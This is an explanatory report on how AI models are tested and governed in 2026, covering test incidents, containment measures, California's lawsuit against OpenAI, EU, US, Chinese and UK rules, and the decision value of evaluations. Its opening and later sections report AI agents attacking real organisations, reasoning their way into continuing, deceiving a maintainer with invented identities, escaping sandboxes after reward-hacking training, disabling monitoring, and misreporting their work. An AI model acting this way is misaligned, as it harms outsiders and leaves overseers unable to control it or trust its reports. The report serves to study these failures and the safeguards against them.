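Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. It later decided that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs.

Researchers reran Mythos 5 from partway through its transcript, adding clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier conversation were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue.

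Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It went ahead much less often when given added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model stopped in the original transcript but usually kept attacking in the reruns, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

Open internet access let AISI's agents reach real people, but it doesn't explain why one of them invented identities to deceive a maintainer. In some runs, AISI mistakenly made the task harder with a faulty prompt, which led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going out of bounds. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

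OpenAI's test had a similar problem. ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Removing impossible tasks would make the test safer, but an agent's response to them is informative, because someone who trusts an agent with real work needs it to report that a job can't be done.

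Training probably contributed too. OpenAI found that its research model increasingly probed for forbidden routes during training, and some of this probing earned rewards. Anthropic deliberately trained a model in 80 flawed environments that made cheating possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems, and none of the public models Anthropic compared it with went as far. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, but Anthropic didn't find a single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

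None of these tests measures how often customers' agents attack anyone. Customers rarely ask for a cyberattack, and the products they use come with safeguards. In one OpenAI test, models using ChatGPT's standard instructions and software were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Even so, if 700 of 1,200 agents would otherwise join an attack, a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven agents taking part.

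### Whether the tests gave warning

The hacking tests revealed faults that Anthropic's alignment audits had missed. Those audits had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, so Anthropic has since built one. In this replica, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

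A transcript is no use as a warning until somebody reads it. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the tests produced a warning before they did their worst damage. The January incident showed that a Claude model under test could attack a real organisation, but Anthropic didn't discover the incident until August, long after it had released Opus 4.6. At OpenAI, responders knew by July 5 that agents had taken over an internal service, yet the tests resumed two days later.

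In *Planned Obsolescence*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last. The attack has led developers to change how they test, but that benefit doesn't justify how they got the warning, because Hugging Face never agreed to take part.

AISI argues that it exists to uncover this kind of behaviour before more capable models spread. Its later, fully simulated test of GPT-6 Astra shows that AISI can look for such behaviour without involving the public. Testers lose some realism by protecting outsiders this way, but that seems clearly worth it for a first look at an unfamiliar model.

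### Containing a test without spoiling it

Developers still need to test models without misuse classifiers. If they tested only the protected model, they could underestimate what someone with stolen weights or a jailbreak could do, and so build safeguards that are too weak.

Containment keeps the model's actions from reaching anyone outside the test. This is separate from what the classifiers do, so a tester can switch them off and still block every connection except the ones the task needs.

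Anthropic has now added a gate to its test environments. A classifier looks for attempts to probe or escape the environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must also commit to a set of rules:

- keep the environment off the internet by default, and check this before every evaluation;
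- have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test starts;
- confirm that the task has a solution;
- tell the model what is out of bounds, with an instruction such as "You should not access the internet" instead of a claim that there is none;
- monitor each run live, and end it if the model leaves the permitted scope.

AISI is adding live monitoring too, and its testers will have to justify internet access each time. OpenAI now requires high-risk model code to run in stronger sandboxes behind two separate layers of network controls. When its monitors page staff, the staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

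A second barrier can greatly reduce the number of harmful runs. Anthropic's first review found six in 141,006 runs. If another barrier had failed one time in 100, independently of the first, the expected number would have been 0.06. This calculation is less reliable when agents share what they learn, because once one gets past a barrier, hundreds may follow.

The barriers also need to work in different ways. When Anthropic ran its safeguards on the three incidents from its first review, the new live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three attacks. But a monitor that reviews the model's reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident because, based on that reasoning, it treated the environment as simulated. A network rule that blocks all outside traffic doesn't depend on the model's reasoning, so it can't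 fail in this way. Anthropic's test, like OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face attack, used known incidents.

Containment can still distort the score. If the gate wrongly ends a run, the model fails a task it might have solved, and this will happen more often on hard tasks that call for unusual methods. Testers should report how many runs the gate ended. An environment without internet access may also understate what an attacker could do with online tools. Anthropic decides case by case whether to allow access, depending on whether it can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of bounds.

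### The 2026 pauses

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. By August 31, it had resumed internal and external evaluations with the new measures in place. It had also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most of that training had restarted by August 31, but some environments were still paused pending a manual review or a better classifier.

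OpenAI stopped ExploitGym on July 20, and five days later it halted all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. In August it paused some other AI training for two weeks, according to Nolan (2026). When OpenAI moved Astra jobs to more secure environments, it prioritized safety and alignment work. This makes sense because a developer that pauses its tests but keeps training learns less about increasingly capable models.

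Incidents continued after the pauses. OpenAI's monitors quickly flagged the training-run escape of September 20, but California alleges that nothing stopped the run automatically and that it continued for another two hours before reviewers intervened. If that is right, OpenAI had working monitors but still had no automatic way to stop a run in response to their alerts.

### California's lawsuit

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit claims that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also claims that OpenAI's testing and training are a public nuisance, which in California law means a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. No court had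 ruled on either claim when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* described the case that month.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 cases. IBTimes UK notes that the higher figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. Beyond testing, the complaint covers OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents in internal use could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

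OpenAI replied that California's suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards.

The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court could count violations differently, but any changes it ordered would probably matter more to OpenAI than the fines.

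Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's timeline partly supports this, because the company knew by July 5 that agents in the same evaluation had taken over an internal service. It could hardly have known which flaw the agents would use next, but it had good reason to expect them to try again.

California argues in its nuisance claim that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value. Much of that value comes from switching off the classifiers, while weak containment and slow detection caused the harm at Hugging Face. The court could therefore require OpenAI to contain its tests properly and still let it measure what its models can do.

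## What do laws and government programmes require of each?

Rules written for AI vary in whether a developer must test its system, whether the system must have runtime safeguards, what evidence the developer must keep or show, and who can stop deployment. The European Union and China have binding rules on all four. The US federal government relies mostly on voluntary agreements, yet in June 2026 it acted against two models within days of a public release, and their developer took them offline. Governments also use laws that were not written for AI. California is suing OpenAI under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

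### EU rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has one set of rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and another for systems with high-risk uses. The strictest duties for models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

Article 55 requires the developers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to document the tests. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against attack. The article doesn't specify any runtime safeguard, so a developer could reduce a risk by adding a classifier, training the model further or limiting who gets access.

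The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Signatories decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and go ahead with a model only if its risks are within that level. They send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these rules. They normally need outside evaluators too, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or nobody qualified is available. The Code lists filters on inputs and outputs as one possible safeguard.

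Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can request a developer's documents. If those aren't enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's sale, or have it withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

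Under the Act, a developer doesn't need the Commission's permission before release, but a bad enough evaluation result can lead to an order to add a safeguard.

### EU rules for high-risk systems

Whether the high-risk rules apply depends on what a system is for. They cover uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, as well as AI serving as a safety component in certain products. They therefore apply to an agent that ranks job applicants, but probably not to one that pays suppliers' invoices.

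The provider of a high-risk system must test it before putting it on the market, using measures and thresholds chosen beforehand. The system must record events automatically, and both the provider and the organisation using it must keep any logs they control for at least six months. People must be able to oversee the system, override its output and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. After release, the provider must monitor its performance and report serious incidents. National authorities can order corrections, a withdrawal or a recall.

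This requires runtime safeguards more explicitly than anything in Article 55 does, but it concerns what people are able to do, not how often they succeed. A recruiter who can override a ranking may still approve 200 rankings a day without reading them, though the logs would help a later reviewer notice that.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the first date to December 2, 2027 and the second to August 2, 2028. It took effect on July 27, 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until December 2027, the company that makes the hiring agent has no duty under these rules to give it a log or a stop button, though the developer of the agent's model may already have to test the model.

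### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary scheme for testing AI models' cyber capabilities. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify.

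A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building would be covered. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The release to partners may itself come well before any public release. An earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

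The scheme does not require developers to take part or to add safeguards. The order also states that its section on testing does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. If tests showed that a model could shut down a power grid, officials could warn the developer and help the grid's operator prepare, but they couldn't use this scheme to block the model's release. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order.

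The White House finished its framework for testing AI models by its August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), but hadn't published it by September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). That month, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies, amid allegations that the administration could be using the framework to hide corruption. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, criticised the framework, and the agencies faced complaints that they had revealed very little about how they test models.

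Keeping the test questions secret prevents developers from training their models on them. But that doesn't explain why the public can't know how the scheme works, since the government could publish its procedures and the number of models it has tested without revealing the questions.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside is in a position to catch mistakes. It proposes that research centres such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the evaluations, while the agencies keep the final decision. It also calls for published criteria for trusted partners, since the order gives none. The centres don't depend on money from AI developers, but they work under contracts with the Department of Defense, so they would be more independent of the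 companies than of the government.

### CAISSI, the federal testing centre

The government's civilian testers work at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small body within the Commerce Department. It was first called the AI Safety Institute and, until recently, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May 2026, it agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before deployment, according to ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026). Under the executive order, however, the Commerce Department is only consulted on the classified tests, and the NSA director makes the decision.

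CAISSI also helps to build tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Scale AI, which developed it with CAISSI, tested about 30 advanced models on it. They typically got about half the questions right, and the best got roughly 67%. Models answered most questions even when they had recognised a possible harmful use, and whether they answered didn't depend on how the risk compared with the benefit.

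Those results could help a developer improve a model's refusals, but CAISSI can't order the developer to do so. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, says the government has to analyse such results and make the policy decisions.

The centre may not be able to do much more with its present resources. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). By November it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear this could lead the centre to soften or withhold its findings, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which is happening, since the centre no longer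 publishes its research.

### The order that took Fable 5 offline

The executive order gives the government no power to block a model, but the Commerce Department restricted two models by requiring a licence. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, a week after Trump signed the order. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that it would need a licence to provide Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5 to any foreign national, anywhere in the world. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that day.

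*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a person close to Anthropic who said the company had tested Fable 5 with the government before the release and had received its approval. In his letter, Lutnick mentioned the risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could deploy the models. Anthropic said the government had told it about a possible jailbreak of the safeguard that stops Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities. It said the jailbreak had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

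An export control expert said the department had never used this power before. Others doubted that the power applied, because customers use these models remotely and export rules don't control remote access. The department lifted the controls by July 1. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the department never explained them.

The episode shows why a test before release can't be a government's only safeguard. If reports of the approval are right, officials cleared the model and then learned something within days that changed their minds. The episode also shows the problem with acting without a published standard. Anthropic warned that if the government recalled every model with a narrow potential jailbreak, no developer could release anything new. The warning is plausible, because AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

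### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers four layers of control. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that companies are expected to:

- monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models don't hack into other systems;
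- have an internal team check whether those controls work;
- have an outside auditor or evaluator check them too;
- give an independent committee of the board the job of overseeing the controls and seeing that problems get fixed.

The accord calls for runtime controls, which the June order doesn't, and for evaluations of both the controls and the models. But it doesn't specify a common auditor or testing method, so one company could hire a demanding auditor for four months, another could hire a friendly one for a week, and both could claim to have complied.

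*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirement, though later legislation could turn parts of it into law. A company that broke its promise might still face legal trouble under existing law if it misled the public about its safeguards, as California claims OpenAI did.

### Bills in Congress

Several bills would replace voluntary promises with legal duties. The American AI Security Act goes furthest in tying release to a test. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on November 10, 2026, and it went to two House committees, according to MeriTalk.

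Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before first releasing them, and again before deploying substantially modified versions. They would also hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30, to look for capabilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could then generally deploy the model only if it followed the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

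Such a review would be an evaluation that could delay a release, and its recommendations might well include runtime safeguards, such as a classifier for hacking requests. The deadline would stop officials from blocking a model by doing nothing. But if the NSA had too few testers to meet it, dangerous models could reach the public unreviewed.

OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities as Critical on September 1 and began releasing the model two days later. If the bill had applied and the NSA had received the model on September 1, the review could have lasted until October 1, or October 31 with an extension. OpenAI could have avoided some of that delay by handing over the model earlier, but the NSA might then have tested an unfinished version.

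Two other lawmakers, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, want to rely more on private auditors. Their draft Great American AI Act, released in June, would require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and undergo audits by independent organisations that the Commerce Department would oversee, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). It would also override state laws on AI models for three years, but states could still regulate how people use AI. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft would give the federal testing centre a basis in law and authorise $100 million a year for it, ten times its current allocation.

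In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the Frontier Act. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the bill would require audits scaled to a company's revenue and resources, and would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict AI development that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill was still under consideration in mid-September.

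The AI Kill Switch Act, also introduced in July, would require developers of advanced systems to maintain runtime safeguards that can suspend the systems or shut them down, including by cutting off users. The government could order a shutdown or restrict a risky model, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. These measures could work for a model on the developer's own servers, but not for downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

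The current Congress ends in early January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers of advanced models must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

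SB 53 legally requires developers to keep promises that used to be voluntary. It doesn't require an independent audit or any particular safeguard, and it gives nobody the power to approve a release. Developers write the promises themselves, including the capability thresholds, so a company with a vague framework has less to comply with. California still has choices to make about implementation, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects them to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

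New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach, with published frameworks and incident reports. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

### China's test for generative AI services

China requires many public chatbots to be tested before launch and to filter what users ask. Under rules in force since August 2023, a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing with the regulator.

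The national standard for these services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, but a provider that wants its filing to succeed has good reason to meet it. It largely follows a 2024 technical document, TC260-003, which set these minimum requirements:

| What the test checks | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are acceptable | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
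| Whether the model refuses what it should | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether it answers what it should | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The document also calls for a list of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering. Providers must check users' inputs with keywords, classifiers or other methods, and refuse to answer questions that are clearly meant to draw out illegal content. If a user enters such material three times in a row or five times in a day, the provider must act, for example by suspending that user's service. Staff must also monitor the service.

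The scheme tests for wrongful refusals as well as missed ones, so a provider cannot pass with a chatbot that refuses everything. The pass marks are fairly low, though. A service could pass despite giving 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and answering 15 of the 300 questions it was supposed to refuse. Results on fixed questions are also of little use for estimating how long a determined attacker would need to find a jailbreak.

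Unlike the American and European tests of dangerous capabilities, the test covers 31 categories of risk that include content violating "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of people's rights. A high score therefore shows mainly that a chatbot avoids forbidden content, and is weak evidence about whether the underlying model could break into a computer network.

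### How the regimes compare

No UK law requires developers to submit advanced models for testing. AISI tests models by agreement with developers, who may act on its findings, and advises the government. It can't order a company to add a safeguard or delay a release. It has still published far more about recent models than CAISI has, which suggests that a testing body's usefulness depends on its budget and freedom to publish as well as its legal powers.

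| Regime | Must the system be tested? | Must it have runtime safeguards? | What evidence must exist? | Who can stop deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Yes, by the developer | It must reduce systemic risks, but can choose how | Test records and incident reports, plus model reports from those who signed the Code | The European Commission |
| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Yes, before sale | Yes, including a way for people to interrupt the system | Technical documents, logs and incident reports | National authorities |
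| US executive order | No | No | None | Nobody under the order |
| White House Accord | Promised, but not enforceable | Promised, but not enforceable | Reports to a board committee | The company itself |
| American AI Security Act (a bill) | Yes, by the NSA | If the NSA recommends them | Information on training, tests and deployment plans | In effect the NSA, if it meets its deadline |
| California's SB 53 | As the developer's own framework provides | As the developer's own framework provides | A published framework, release reports and incident reports | Nobody under this law, though the state can seek fines |
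| China, public generative AI services | Yes, before launch, for services that could influence public opinion | Yes, including input checks and refusals | A security assessment and a filing | The regulator |
| UK | No | No | None for AISI | Not AISI |

The row for the executive order leaves out export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic even though the order itself gave it no power to do so.

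### Should tests be mandatory?

Gottheimer argues for compulsory reviews on the grounds that a government should examine powerful models before their public release, and that voluntary testing can't guarantee this. Developers can decline to take part, and those with the most to hide have the most reason to decline. He accepts that outside testing organisations can help developers, but argues that they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. In cybersecurity, for example, the NSA may know of attack methods or weaknesses that private testers don't.

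He also says the aim isn't to stop AI, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Other industries already work under government safety standards. The Associated Press compares AI with cars, which federal researchers crash-test before publishing the results and setting national standards. The comparison is imperfect because a crash test measures a fairly stable property of a car, while a new jailbreak or better scaffolding can change what a model does a week after the test.

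Opponents worry about delay and competition. Trump has dismissed calls for a slower pace and suggested that strong regulation would drive AI companies into bankruptcy. Erin Houchin, a Republican who supports the Great American AI Act, argues that 50 different state laws would help China overtake the US. Her objection is to rules that differ between states, which a single federal test would avoid. Delay is a real drawback, especially when a new model fixes a dangerous fault in the old one, so a mandatory scheme would need a fast route for safety updates.

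A more serious objection is that a short test can't rule out a dangerous capability. If officials treat a 30-day review as proof of safety, the company may see less need to monitor the model after release, and the public may trust it too much. These risks are more a reason to combine tests with runtime safeguards and incident reports than to drop the tests. They are also a reason to avoid calling a model "approved" just because testers found nothing.

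The power to block a release could also be abused. Relations between Anthropic and the administration had broken down before the June letter, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Whatever the real reason for the letter, an official who applies a secret threshold and doesn't have to explain decisions could use a safety review to punish a company. But the government acted without any mandatory testing law. A statute with published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal would probably protect developers better than the improvised use of export controls did.

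Legislators could also require tests without requiring permission to release a model. A developer would have to let a qualified outsider test the model and publish the main findings, but could then decide whether to release it. This would cause less delay and leave less room for political abuse, though a reckless company could ignore the findings unless another law allowed someone to intervene.

Any mandatory scheme also needs enough testers. CAISSI's current budget is $10 million a year, so if it reviewed 20 models a year and did nothing else, it would have $500,000 for each. That would have to pay for staff, secure computers and tests in several fields, and a model could need another review after substantial modifications.

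## Can an evaluation reduce harm if it blocks nothing?

An evaluation that blocks nothing itself can still prevent harm if its findings change what somebody does, such as when a developer holds back a model that failed. In decision theory, a test has value for a decision only if at least one possible result would lead to a different choice. Even a perfectly accurate test therefore can't improve a release decision if the developer will release the model whatever the test finds.

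### What a test adds to a release decision

Suppose a developer believes there is a 10% chance that its new system is dangerous. On a single scale of benefit and harm, releasing the system is worth +20 if it is safe and −100 if it is dangerous. Withholding it is worth 0. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

release untested = 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8

A test is available that catches 80% of dangerous systems and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. Out of 100 such systems, 81 would be safe and pass, and 2 would be dangerous and pass anyway. If the developer releases only systems that pass:

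release only after a pass = 0.81 × 20 − 0.02 × 100 = 14.2

The test adds 6.2 to the value, entirely because the developer withholds the 17 systems in 100 that fail, 8 of which are dangerous. If the developer released those 17 too, the value would drop back to 8.

A test too weak to change the developer's decision also adds nothing. With these payoffs, release is worthwhile as long as the chance of danger is below one in six. A failure on the test described above raises that chance from 10% to 47%, so the developer should withhold the system. If the test caught only 15% of dangerous systems, a failure would raise the chance to about 14%, and the developer should still release the system. Withholding every system that failed this weaker test would be worth 7.7, slightly less than not testing.

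### When a safeguard is also available

Now add a runtime safeguard that makes a safe system a little less useful and a dangerous one much less harmful. The payoffs become +17 and −10. The developer could use the safeguard on every system, or only on those that fail the test:

always use it = 0.9 × 17 − 0.1 × 10 = 14.3

use it only after a failed test = 14.2 + 0.09 × 17 − 0.08 × 10 = 14.93

The test now adds 0.63 instead of 6.2. Likewise, the safeguard adds 6.3 for a developer that doesn't test, but only 0.73 for one that tests and withholds failures. The two partly substitute for each other because they prevent much of the same harm.

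| Policy | Overall value | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Release untested, without the safeguard | 8 | 10 |
| Test, and withhold systems that fail | 14.2 | 2 |
| Use the safeguard on every system, without testing | 14.3 | 1 |
| Test, and use the safeguard only on systems that fail | 14.93 | 2.8 |
| Use the safeguard on every system, and withhold those that fail | 13.57 | 0.2 |

The policy with the highest value does not minimize harm. Using the safeguard selectively raises value by 0.63 because most safe systems no longer lose value to it, but expected harm rises from 1 to 2.8 because dangerous systems that pass the test are released without protection. A developer that gives more weight to avoiding harm than these payoffs do might use the safeguard on every system and also withhold those that fail the test.

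The example also assumes that the safeguard reduces the harm from 100 to 10, which the developer can confirm only by testing the safeguard. If the safeguard had no effect on dangerous systems, using it on every system would be worth 5.3, which is worse than releasing every system without tests or safeguards. Testing the safeguard therefore complements it, even where testing the model partly substitutes for it.

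### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

In September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model failed internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

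The model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which press coverage didn't identify. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. The model was also less likely than its predecessor to slack off when a task became difficult. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains that OpenAI had to weigh this improvement in persistence against the risk of unsafe or unauthorised behaviour.

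This is good evidence that a developer's own tests can stop a release, though the tests may not have been the only reason. OpenAI had just paused training of its most capable models after a run of incidents, and Altman had publicly backed a slower pace of development. In other circumstances, the same scores might have led to a different decision.

Nobody has measured how much harm OpenAI prevented by dropping GPT-6.1. Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, nearly two months after dropping the earlier update, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The public therefore avoided between two and seven weeks of GPT-6.1 and gained whatever improvement GPT-6.2 brought. Measuring that improvement would require scores for both models on the same tests.

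GPT-6.2 wasn't clearly better on honesty. OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still investigating the cause when it released the models. OpenAI went ahead despite this decline in one kind of reporting, although poor reporting to users had helped to stop GPT-6.1. The problem may have been milder in GPT-6.2, but outsiders can't check that without knowing what score would have blocked the release.

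OpenAI did use other test results to choose GPT-6.2's safeguards. One internal test used security flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine that had become public between June and August. GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Because of findings like this, OpenAI tightened its default restrictions on high-risk cybersecurity requests. According to Infobae, the company accepts that the restrictions limit some legitimate research and make the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted cybersecurity work. This loss of usefulness corresponds to the drop from +20 to +17 in the example. It is unknown whether the restrictions have prevented any attacks.

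### Flaws found and fixed

An outside tester can also report a flaw that the developer then repairs. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) describes how the UK AI Security Institute red-teamed biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic and found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new ways to build universal jailbreaks. Beaumont, the institute's director, says the institute helped to fix critical vulnerabilities.

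This could reduce harm. A tester finds a prompt that gets past a classifier and sends it to the developer, the developer retrains the classifier, and the tester checks that the prompt no longer works. The government needs no power over the developer, because the developer also wants the flaw fixed. But Beaumont is describing his own organisation's achievements, and he gives no figures for how well the attacks worked before and after the repairs.

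The number of flaws found can't replace those figures. The institute's exercise with the security company Grey Swan identified 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents, but many of them could have had the same cause. Fixing one jailbreak also helps little if an attacker can quickly find another, so testers should measure how much effort it takes to find a new one after the fix. AISI has reported that jailbreaking takes longer than it did, but this can't be credited to its tests alone, because developers had also added new classifiers.

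Repairs don't always carry over to the next model. OpenAI says it retested GPT-6 Astra with jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. In its tests of the GPT-6.2 models, they at first resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra, so the company adjusted what they refuse. thezvi thinks this only partly solved the problem. Rerunning old attacks lets a developer notice such a decline before release, but the developer still has to decide how much of a decline to accept.

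### Public comparison

The best measurements of what happens after an evaluation come from studies of an older technology, software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru gave the companies the results and then published them with the companies named.

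Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, tested the products again on the same photographs in August 2018 and added two companies that the first study had not covered. These are the error rates for darker-skinned women:

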